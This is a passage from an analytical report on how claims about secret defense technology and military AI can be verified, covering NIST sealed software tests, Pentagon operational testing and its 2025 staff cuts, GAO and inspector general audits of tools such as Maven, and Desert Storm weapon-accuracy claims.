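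In June 2005 NBC News reported that the analysis behind the alert was wrong, without naming Montgomery. Ridge confirmed to NBC that there had been no secret messages but defended the alert, saying other information had contributed to it. Montgomery and Trepp had meanwhile fallen out over money and ownership of the code. Their dispute led to an FBI investigation and a lawsuit, and court papers from the lawsuit made the allegations of faked tests public. In 2013 John Brennan, then the nominee for CIA director, told the Senate in writing that the government had found that the technology was not a source of accurate information.

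Secrecy helped the arrangement survive the French finding. According to Risen, CIA officials were reluctant to tell the Pentagon what had happened, and the Pentagon kept working with Montgomery. His company won more than $20 million in federal contracts, by The Nevada Independent's count. The Justice Department invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court on national security grounds. An embarrassed agency would also have kept quiet, so the government's silence doesn't show that Montgomery's work was important, though he cited it as a sign that it was.

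The secrecy order in the Nevada lawsuit between Montgomery and Trepp did not cover the software. The judge ordered Montgomery to produce it and imposed a penalty of $2,500 a day when he refused. He settled the case without handing it over. In 2015 he sued Risen for libel, and Risen's lawyers asked for the software as well. Two days before a hearing on the request, Montgomery gave the FBI hard drives that he said contained his only copy. Two months later he said he did not believe the software was on them. The CIA searched for a copy and found none.

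Montgomery suggested that he could not produce the software because it was classified, which Contreras doubted. Contreras ruled against him, and an appeals court agreed in *Montgomery v. Risen* (Pillard, 2017), calling his product "software that could never be verified." Both courts found that Montgomery had offered virtually no evidence that the software worked, but neither ruled that it was a hoax. In November 2022 he was still asking the Nevada court to narrow the secrecy restrictions, according to a filing in *Montgomery v. eTreppid Technologies* (2022).

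### How NIST tests sealed software

For more than two decades NIST has tested face recognition software from companies that keep their methods secret. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. NIST publishes a specification for how the software must accept photographs and return answers.
2. Each vendor compiles its algorithm into a sealed file, which NIST can run but cannot easily read. The vendor keeps the source code and training data.
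3. NIST checks that the software gives the same answers on government computers as on the vendor's.
4. NIST runs the software on a held-out test set of photographs.
5. It compares the answers with the known identities and counts the missed matches at a fixed rate of false ones.
6. It publishes the scores beside the developers' names.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* acknowledges that NIST's reports don't explain how the software works, because NIST never learns this. Holding the false match rate constant stops vendors from reducing their misses simply by accepting more doubtful matches.

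In 2018 the main test set had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). By March 2026 vendors had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the track in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. An entry that ranked 112th in one category missed 1.08 percent of true matches at a setting that wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

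Even one false match per million comparisons would be too many for some uses. NIST also tests searches for one face in a large collection. At that rate, a search through photographs of 12 million strangers would return about 12 wrong people, so a system for large searches needs a stricter setting.

In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest face recognition search tests. The tests included a collection of 12 million identities, and the company said it had cut errors on visa photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Like the published figures for Maven, these come from an interested party, and IDEMIA chose which results to advertise. But NIST ran the tests and publishes competitors' scores, so a customer can check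 the claim.

The product on sale may not perform as well as the version NIST tested. NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes from vendors' research laboratories. A buyer who relies on a NIST score should therefore either require the vendor to deliver the tested version or run its own test on the version it receives.

### Testing targeting and analysis tools

An agency could test a detector for drone or satellite images in much the same way. It would run each vendor's sealed software on a classified computer with no outside connection, so the vendor would not see the images. The vendor would have to trust the agency not to extract the weights from the file, although running the tests inside secure hardware might reduce that risk. Afterwards the agency could publish a ranking or one overall score and withhold the more sensitive details.

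Ground truth would be much harder to get. Police and visa files already contain several photographs of the same person, whereas an agency may have few confirmed images of a rare launcher. If a detector finds 45 out of 50 launchers, measured recall is 90 percent, but true recall could plausibly be from 79 to 96 percent. With 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. These ranges assume independent cases, and 50 pictures of one convoy provide far less evidence than pictures of 50 launchers in different places.

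Non-targets are easier to find, but the tester needs many of them. The invented launcher detector needed a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.1 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than that, a tester would have to run it on about 3,000 vehicles that aren't launchers without a false alarm. An enemy may also change its camouflage or put out decoys after the test, so the agency would have to keep collecting new cases.

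Language models that summarize or analyze intelligence are harder still to test. Two good summaries of the same reports can differ in almost every sentence, so experts have to grade the answers, and they may disagree. Testing a model on past crises with known outcomes can be misleading because its training data may include those outcomes. Many of the best models run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor could record the test questions, so the test set is no longer reliably hidden once it has been used. The agency can avoid this by running the model on its own classified network, if the contract allows it and the vendor cannot read the logs.

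Test scores go out of date quickly when vendors update their models often. One company's new face recognition entry ranked 178th in a category where its predecessor had ranked 289th, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026). If a language model changes every month, a test that takes three months will always describe an old version. The General Services Administration repeatedly runs the same tests on leading models, partly to decide whether new versions justify their higher prices. An agency that does this needs to keep adding new questions, because vendors can gradually tune their models to a fixed test even if they see only the scores.

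A sealed test also covers only the model. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said the quality of a vendor's services affects results more than the quality of its algorithms.

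## Operational tests by independent military testers

In an operational test, typical users carry out realistic missions with the complete system, including the radios and screens around the model, while an opponent tries to defeat it. Testers from outside the program office judge how well the users did. A sealed test leaves out all of these except the model. For a targeting tool, a good operational test could support a claim about a team's decisions as well as one about the model's accuracy.

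### From test plan to verdict

Each military service has an operational test agency that plans and runs the tests. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) keeps a list of programs it oversees, approves their test plans, and writes its own evaluations. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and also cover special access programs, so secrecy alone does not exempt a system.

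Test planning should begin early in the program, so that officials set measurable requirements. Testers base test missions on how the military plans to use the system, and list the terrain, weather and threats that might affect it. They then decide how many trials to run and what will count as success. For a launcher detector, they might require a crew to find and correctly identify a launcher within five minutes.

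Testers should test the version of the system that troops will receive, or one very like it, and trained operators should run it. Where relevant, the test includes extreme weather, jamming and cyberattacks.

Afterwards the testers decide which trials were valid and score them. If crews succeed in 27 of 36 trials, but officials discard six of the failures because of faulty range equipment, the success rate rises from 75 to 90 percent. Discarding the six may be right, but someone with no stake in the result should decide. The department also requires a formal process for deciding whether data from earlier tests are good enough to count, and for rechecking those data after hardware or software changes.

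The evaluation produces separate findings on effectiveness, suitability, survivability under attack and, for weapons, lethality. A system is operationally effective if typical users can accomplish their mission with it. It is operationally suitable if they can keep it running, which depends on its reliability, its safety and their training. A system can pass on one measure and fail on another. FlightGlobal reports that the office found a new jammer at least as good as its predecessor against the threats tested, but rated it unsuitable, mainly because it was unreliable.

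The director sends the findings to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. For a major weapon, the law requires this report before full-rate production begins, but a negative report does not stop the purchase. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for removing the director, according to the text of the law in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. Another passage, reproduced by PolicyRisk, makes the director independent of the officials who buy weapons.

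DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the office's verdicts for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and totals for the previous nine years.

| Finding | 2025 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The counts leave out systems that passed only in part, such as the four that the office rated partly effective in 2025. The office withholds a full pass so often that it probably doesn't approve systems automatically, so its favorable verdicts are stronger evidence than a vendor's figures.

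However, the office had too little data to reach one or more of the findings in 10 of the 28 system evaluations it published in 2025. It judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of 26 cases. The reasons it gave included test versions that differed from the fielded ones and test ranges that could not reproduce realistic conditions.

### The Sergeant York gun

Congress created the office in 1983, when many members no longer trusted the services to judge their own weapons. According to a letter to the defense secretary from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the scandals behind the Senate's 91–5 vote included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed a series of tests.

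The Sergeant York had two 40-millimeter guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter's, mounted on a tank chassis. The Army wanted it to protect armored units from low-flying aircraft, especially Soviet helicopters that could hover near the treetops and fire missiles. In 1981 the Army chose Ford Aerospace to build the gun, and the next year it committed to production, before realistic tests had shown that ordinary crews could use the gun in battle. At a demonstration in early 1982, the guns reportedly swung toward the reviewing stand and sent spectators diving for cover. The company blamed water that got into the electronics when staff washed the vehicle. In later trials the radar had trouble distinguishing hovering helicopters from the ground and trees.

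The new test office had no director until 1985, when John Krings took the job. He oversaw that year's operational tests and reported that the gun did not protect troops effectively. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The gun could hit some targets, and a contractor could have gotten a respectable score by choosing favorable demonstrations. But it failed in tests with realistic tactics, where soldiers had to defend an armored force against aircraft.

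In 1986 Congress extended the law to live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether it and its crew would survive. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the change to unrealistic tests of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle.

### How many trials are enough

Live trials are expensive, so testers usually run few of them. Suppose that crews using a launcher detector succeed in 27 of 30 trials. The observed success rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 percent, so the system could plausibly fail more than a quarter of the time or almost never.

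Even a perfect score may prove little. If a system succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least p, testers need enough successes that a worse system would have had at most a 5 percent chance of matching them:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system is at least 95 percent reliable, testers need 59 successes without a failure. If the system fails once, they need 93 trials in total for the same claim. Six successes in six trials show only that the true success rate is probably above 0.05^(1/6), or about 61 percent.

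Real samples can be even smaller. FlightGlobal reports that a new Navy missile succeeded in one of three tests against simulated air defenses in fiscal 2025. The confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1 to 91 percent. The failures were useful because they gave engineers something to investigate, but three tests are too few to give a good estimate of how often the missile will work.

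The office's own record is also limited by small samples. The share of systems it found effective fell from 53 percent to 36 percent in 2025, but the 2025 figure represents only 4 of 11 systems, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 69 percent. The fall could easily be due to chance or to which programs happened to finish testing that year.

Repeating a trial under the same conditions adds little, just as taking more pictures of a single convoy does. Thirty trials by one crew on one clear afternoon mostly show how that crew performs in similar conditions.

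### The Homing Overlay Experiment

More trials do not help if the target is too easy. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the Army tried to destroy mock nuclear warheads in space by ramming them with an interceptor that homed in on their heat. The first three attempts, in 1983, missed. The fourth hit its target on June 10, 1984, and supporters of President Reagan's missile defense program cited it as evidence that the idea could work.

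In August 1993 The New York Times reported that former officials claimed the program had rigged the fourth test to fool the Soviet Union. One said the target had carried a radio beacon and the interceptor had carried a receiver. Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate.

GAO reported in July 1994 that the program had a deception plan. If an interceptor passed close to the target without hitting it, the program would set off explosives on the target so that Soviet sensors would register a hit. In the early tests the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work, and according to the records, officials had dropped the plan before the fourth test.

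GAO did not confirm the claim that the Army had rigged the hit. The available data indicated that the interceptor had found the target with its own heat sensor. But the Army had made the target easier to see by heating it before launch and having it fly side-on. Those steps raised its infrared signature 110 percent above the realistic signature first proposed for the program. GAO considered this reasonable for an experiment meant to show that a hit was possible. It also found that the department had described the hit fairly to Congress but had never disclosed the changes to the target.

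The interceptor hit its target, but the test was much weaker evidence that it could hit a Soviet warhead. The same problem can arise with AI. For example, finding the 18th Airborne Corps' inflatable tank in the open did not show that the system could find a tank under netting.

### What AI adds

Testers have to cover many more conditions when a system uses AI. Suppose a detector's performance depends on four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, day or night, and three kinds of camouflage. That makes 96 combinations, and testing each one 59 times would take 5,664 trials. The Department of Defense's page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

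Testers can run fewer trials by using design of experiments, a technique the test office recommends. Five factors with two settings each, such as day or night and snow or no snow, make 32 combinations. With a well-chosen 16, testers can compare eight trials by day with eight by night, then regroup the same 16 to estimate the effect of snow and each of the other factors. This approach depends on the factors having largely separate effects. A neural network might do well in snow and against white netting separately but fail when the two are combined. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the test office warns that AI models often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

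A sensible tester would therefore run the model on thousands of stored images first, look for combinations where it fails, and use the live trials to test those. Simulations can add cases, but testers have to check the simulation against physical tests, because an error in how it draws snow, for example, could make the detector look better or worse than it is.

An enemy will also adapt, whereas confidence intervals describe how a system would do against the same kinds of threats it faced in the test. Testers can have a skilled team play the enemy and let it change tactics between trials, but they still need good intelligence about what real opponents have. The office reports that the intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programs.

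Results also vary with the users, since even an accurate tool can make a team careless. The Department of Defense's guidebook for earlier, developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), has testers examine "calibrated trust," which means that users rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants.

Testers comparing teams with and without the tool would need roughly 150 independent cases for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 84 to 94 percent correct decisions. They need more if a few crews handle all the cases, because each crew's habits affect all of its decisions.

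The office's annual report notes that surveys are often the only way to study operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys don't measure accuracy well, because operators can be comfortable with a tool that misleads them.

Finally, live trials, like sealed tests, go out of date when the vendor updates the model. The 2024 manual says that operational testing must keep pace with changes to the model and continue after the system enters service. An agency could retest the model on the stored images after every update and repeat the live trials when the scores shift or users' tasks change. This would require a permanent staff of testers.

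The manual has good rules for hidden test data. Developers may see the ordinary test set, but the testers must also keep a held-out set that shares no items with the other sets. This held-out set should include unfamiliar and faulty inputs and grow over time. The manual also lists precision and recall among the measures to use, and requires testers to evaluate people and machine together.

It does not apply to generative AI, which includes the large language models that the Pentagon has been putting on its classified networks, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The office wrote that it would add these when test methods matured. The general rules for operational testing still apply to such systems, but without the detailed procedures for AI.

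The office has published little that would help an outsider judge a particular AI system. Its latest annual report has no chapter on Maven. Maven may still have undergone operational testing, since one of the military services could have tested it or the results could be secret. The office also lists a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee as complete. That report covers testing the survivability of AI systems, or how well they hold up under attack. The office says in its annual report that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems will require expertise in software integration and data analytics.

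### The 2025 cuts

By the time the office published that report in March 2026, it had lost many of the people who might have supplied the expertise. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within a week. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

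GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Electronic warfare was one field where expertise was short.

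Two practical problems directly affect the testing of secret systems. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, manages the department's raw test data, and the end of its contract support disrupted the staff's access to the data for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure workspace that testers need to open classified files, even when they have the right clearance, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

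Much of this evidence comes from employees whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, so they may have a pessimistic view of the effects. The losses of data and workspace are easier to verify. Military Times (2026) points out that GAO identified a risk rather than a confirmed case of a defective system reaching troops. With fewer testers, though, such a case would be harder to discover.

Accounts differ on the number of positions before the cuts. The civilian positions in GAO's staffing table add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The senator's letter, citing another page of the same review, gives a starting figure of 126 authorized positions. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also gives 126, but adds that only 106 of them were filled at the time.

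GAO's table may omit units that no longer exist. According to Military Times, the reorganization abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defense and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Neither appears in the table. The staff of those directorates could account for the 37 missing positions, but this is a guess. By January 2026, the office had recovered to about half or about a third of its former size, depending on the starting figure.

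### Which programs the office still covers

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. POGO reported different figures, a drop from 251 to 152, perhaps because it compared lists from different dates.

The drop overstates the loss of coverage, because some programs had finished testing, the department had canceled others, and the office had merged several entries. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Without a published count for each reason, outsiders cannot tell how many programs left the list for lack of staff time.

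The office covers fast-track programs less fully. These programs use a route called the middle tier of acquisition, which lets the Pentagon build prototypes and field new equipment quickly by skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Staff told GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

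GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programs and other programs outside the major ones, such as classified programs. At present, a secret AI tool could fall under the general testing rules without the office choosing to examine it.

### The case for speed and savings

Hegseth's memo said that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. He made a broader argument in a speech that November, which Military Times quotes: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The reasoning is that troops may die while waiting for a weapon that is good enough.

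GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) supports part of this argument. It found that the Pentagon expected 79 major programs to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capabilities. It also found that the Pentagon's testing policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not require practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly as the design changes, using detailed digital models and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

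But GAO wrote that programs often start from optimistic assumptions, which tests later expose, and it did not blame testing for most of the delay. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to modernize its test facilities, which follows from GAO's diagnosis, but also to reduce test oversight, which does not.

Quade plans for the office to merge contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as possible, so that testers find faults while they are cheap to fix. This should suit AI, because the same data can show how a model changes from one version to the next. But the office would also rely more on tests run by people with a stake in the result, and a smaller office has fewer people to check their work.

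The savings are hard to weigh because the memo gives no calculation for the $300 million a year. The government spent $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York, which equals six years of the claimed savings before adjusting for inflation. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

After Hegseth's memo, Congress passed the 2026 defense authorization act, which required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 bill would create a central repository of test facilities available to the military and allow regional test hubs. Those changes might make tests easier to arrange, but they would not replace the lost staff. The Congressional Research Service reported that on June 24, 2026, the Senate majority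 leader moved to bring the Senate's version of the bill up for debate.

### The missing annual reports

The office's annual reports have been the main way for outsiders to learn what its testers found. According to POGO, the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website on July 30, 2026. Its publications page now offers only a list of programs under oversight, which requires an official identity card to open. POGO found on August 17 that many of the reports were still online for anyone who knew the exact address, and it posted its own copies.

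A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, since a language model can combine hundreds of harmless remarks about faulty radars and slow repairs much faster than a team of analysts could. But all of the reports were unclassified and foreign governments have had years to copy them, so removing the links mainly inconveniences people who hadn't already saved copies. The argument is stronger for future reports, from which the office could omit particular details while still publishing its verdicts.

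The law also requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that is free of distribution controls. POGO argues that the removal appears to violate both this law and a second one, which requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by August 26, 2026. A limited search in early December found no public reply and no restored page.

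## Audits by GAO and inspectors general

The test office has taken down its annual reports, but GAO and the inspectors general still publish many of theirs. Their auditors read an agency's files, interview its staff and compare what they find with a standard, but they seldom run trials. An auditor with the right clearance can also read secret test results and check whether they support what officials have said in public, as GAO did for weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War. Recent audits of military AI by GAO and the Pentagon inspector general are mostly process audits, which check whether rules, staff and procedures are in place, not whether a system works.

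### How an audit reaches a finding

Auditors start by choosing criteria, such as a law, a contract or a recognized good practice. They gather evidence of what the agency did and compare it with the criteria. If the two differ, they look for the cause and the consequences, then recommend a remedy.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how officials monitored four contracts and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University, all awarded between September 2018 and February 2020. The criteria were federal purchasing regulations and Pentagon policy. The evaluators concluded that officials had monitored the work as the rules required, but that the Maven team had never formally documented its monitoring methods. They warned that monitoring could lapse as the program grew and staff changed, and recommended that the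 team put its procedures in writing. The team did, and the inspector general closed the recommendation.

An audit's criteria largely determine what it can reveal. The evaluators chose purchasing rules, so they could complete the audit without reporting how many vehicles Maven found. If they had chosen a minimum recall, they would have had to ask for the models' scores.

Auditors normally show the agency a draft and publish its reply. Neither GAO nor an inspector general can force an agency to act, and recommendations can stay open for years. For example, GAO asked the Pentagon to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had provided nothing further.

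### What secret material auditors may see

GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A 2011 directive from the Director of National Intelligence tells agencies to cooperate with GAO and not to refuse requests wholesale. It also tells them to generally withhold information about "core" intelligence activities, including collection operations and analytical techniques, when that information falls under the jurisdiction of the congressional intelligence committees. GAO might therefore learn how an agency bought an AI tool for analysts but have trouble finding out how well the analysts did with it.

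Auditors can't ask about a special access program they have never heard of. The defense committees receive annual reports on these programs and can direct GAO to examine one, but only if their members know enough about the program to be worried about it.

Inspectors general start with better access than GAO because they work inside the agencies they audit. They can also subpoena documents from companies, which could help when a vendor withholds information. GAO can usually examine a contractor's records that directly concern a negotiated contract. Lawmakers designed that right for checking costs and payments, and it is unclear whether it would cover a model's weights.

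The Pentagon's inspector general works under the Secretary of Defense's control when an audit requires information about subjects such as sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretary may block such an audit or stop it at any point. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the responsible committees in Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to give them reasons. The CIA director has a similar power over that agency's inspector general and must explain any use of it to the intelligence committees within seven days.

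The secretary's power to stop an audit has a legitimate purpose, since an audit could expose a planned operation. But AI for choosing targets falls almost entirely within the listed subjects on which the secretary can stop audits. Congress would learn that the secretary had stopped an audit, though the public might not.

### GAO's October 2026 study of Pentagon AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy on "Responsible AI." This is the department's approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy, and the department also expects the policy to speed adoption by reassuring users. In 2021 the department set out six basic tenets, and in 2022 it listed 64 planned efforts to put them into practice.

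The auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the 10 included the NGA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, Special Operations Command and all the military services except the Coast Guard, which belongs to another department. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

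EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the department's tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs once it was in use, and the other seven said someone would. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks.

The answers about monitoring are the most relevant to effectiveness. An agency that doesn't monitor a detector in use won't notice when snow or a software update worsens its performance, and can't know its current precision. But a "yes" could mean anything from a weekly check against ground truth to a dashboard that counts alerts. The answers about requirements are harder to interpret, because a system might have a strict accuracy requirement that its managers did not connect with the tenets.

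GAO warned that the findings don't generalize to the rest of the department. It chose the 10 cases rather than drawing them at random, and officials told it in February 2026 that they knew of 378 uses of AI and that the true number was probably higher. Even in a random sample, four out of 10 would be consistent with anything from about 12 to 74 percent of all uses. Officials also answered the survey about their own programs, and some may have given the answer they thought GAO wanted.

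The findings about the central office come from its own records and officials, not from the sample. By February 2026, the division responsible for the policy had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, a figure that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 planned efforts were unfinished. A council for sharing problems and solutions did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because its organizers were busy with a toolkit for generative AI.

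Bot Mutiny describes two survey responses that show classification and vendor secrecy hindering the department's own staff. The Marine Corps said the tools for applying the policy were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said too little information was available about the data, algorithms or characteristics of vendors' proprietary models.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. Neither change would require anyone to measure a system's accuracy, though a better-staffed division might help programs do so.

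### What inspectors general have reported on AI

The regulations cited in the 2022 Maven evaluation call for contracts with measurable standards and a plan that sets an acceptable level of quality for each product. The evaluators could have provided evidence about performance by reporting how often the vendors' models reached that level. Instead, they wrote that the technical monitor had followed the deliverables closely.

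Maven officials later gave GAO a less reassuring account for its purchasing report, saying that vague requirements had made it hard to hold vendors to their deliverables. Both accounts can be true, because a monitor can attend every review and record every delivery, as the rules require, and still lack a firm standard that would justify rejecting a poor model.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covers the office's policies but not the AI products it bought and developed. The evaluators had planned to examine both, but they dropped the products because the policies were so far behind, and said they would consider evaluating the products later. A directive defining the office's role had been due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the need to consult the whole department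 and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

It is reasonable to sort out who is responsible for AI before examining individual products. But the military was already using Maven in operations, and the inspector general could have examined its accuracy without waiting for the directive.

The inspectors general of the intelligence agencies have published little on AI, and most of that also concerns management. In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general warned that agencies were investing in AI without investing equally in its oversight. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI for intelligence work. Both agencies were at an early stage, and the FBI had trouble telling when a commercial product contained AI. Classified audits may well contain performance scores, but they lend little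 support to public claims because the public cannot read them.

### Whether good process is evidence that a system works

Good process is weak evidence of effectiveness, because careful offices also buy tools that fail. Suppose that half of all AI tools work. Suppose also that 80 percent of the ones that work would pass a process audit, and so would 60 percent of the ones that don't. Then the chance that a tool works after passing is:

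0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

The audit raises the chance that the tool works from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If the tool had instead passed an accuracy test that 90 percent of working tools and 10 percent of tools that don't work would pass, the chance would rise from 50 to 90 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for military AI. Someone could measure them by checking whether programs with good process audits later scored better in operational tests.

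The value of an audit depends largely on which process the auditors check. A council charter is almost no evidence that a detector can find launchers. It would be much stronger evidence if an independent team had tested the detector on held-out images and managers had rejected earlier versions with low scores. An auditor could confirm and publish both facts without releasing a secret score.

Process audits are better at showing that a claim lacks support. In Federal News Network's *NSA didn’t oversee a $400M contract very well*, Robert Storch, then the NSA's inspector general, discussed a non-AI contract. In five years, the agency had never completed a full evaluation of the contractor's performance. The work may still have been good, but an NSA official who praised it would have had no such evaluation to cite.

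Agencies can also satisfy many recommendations with paperwork. GAO had earlier asked the Pentagon to review its AI strategy regularly, and closed the recommendation after the department issued guidance describing an annual review. The guidance was a fair response, but it provided no evidence about any AI system.

GAO has criteria for a more demanding audit in its 2021 framework for auditing AI, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Auditors using it are supposed to ask whether an agency has defined performance measures and tested against them. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for metrics of how new AI affects missions. If the department collects these metrics, GAO could check them against the underlying records, as it did with figures after the Gulf War.

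### The Desert Storm air campaign

Operation Desert Storm began on January 17, 1991, with 38 days of bombing before the main ground attack on Iraqi forces. The Pentagon and arms makers later credited stealth aircraft and guided weapons with remarkable accuracy, and the Pentagon cited their performance when deciding what to buy next. Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell asked GAO to find out how well the weapons had worked. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) is the fullest public account.

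The auditors combined two sets of wartime records. An Air Force research group's database of strikes listed the aircraft and weapons sent against each target, and Defense Intelligence Agency reports used intelligence gathered during the war to assess damage to targets. The auditors also read unit reports and contractors' studies and interviewed more than 100 American pilots. They then compared public claims with the combined evidence.

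The best-known claim was about the F-117, a stealth aircraft that attacked at night with laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon told Congress that 80 percent of the bombs the aircraft dropped had hit their targets. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. In some cases, remarks in the records indicated that the aircraft's video did not support the hit.

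GAO also counted planned strikes in which the pilot never released a bomb. Pilots released bombs on only 75 percent of scheduled missions. The chance that a planned strike would hit its target was therefore:

High estimate: 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%

Low estimate: 0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 41%

The high estimate accepts every reported hit. The low estimate implies that about 55 percent of released bombs hit, roughly the rate if every doubtful hit was a miss. So about half of the gap between 80 and 41 percent comes from counting planned strikes instead of released bombs, and the other half comes from discounting hits with weak evidence. A missing video does not prove a miss, so the true rate could be anywhere in the range.

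Both ways of counting are legitimate. Bombs released is the right denominator for judging the bomb and its guidance, but a commander deciding how many strikes to plan needs the hit rate per planned strike. To get 80 hits, the commander would plan 100 strikes according to the official figure, but between 133 and 195 according to GAO's. GAO still considered the F-117's rate "highly effective." An AI vendor could similarly report a detector's accuracy only on the images it managed to process, leaving out those ruined by cloud or poor quality.

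The Pentagon reported a 98 percent success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile, but that rate counted every successful launch, even if the missile missed its target. GAO reported the share of missiles that reached and hit their targets, but the Pentagon had those numbers deleted from the public version of the report.

Other claims came from the manufacturers.

| Maker's claim | GAO's finding |
|---|---|
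| On the first night, 30 F-117s struck 37 important targets and collapsed Iraq's air defenses (Lockheed) | Records showed reported hits on 21 of the 37. Damage reports on 11 air defense targets confirmed 2 complete kills |
| "One target, one bomb" (Texas Instruments, on its laser guidance) | In a sample of 20 targets, each received at least 2 bombs. The average was 4 and the maximum 10 |
| The F-16 can perform any mission in any weather, day or night (General Dynamics) | Cloud, haze, smoke and dust hampered or prevented the use of guided weapons |
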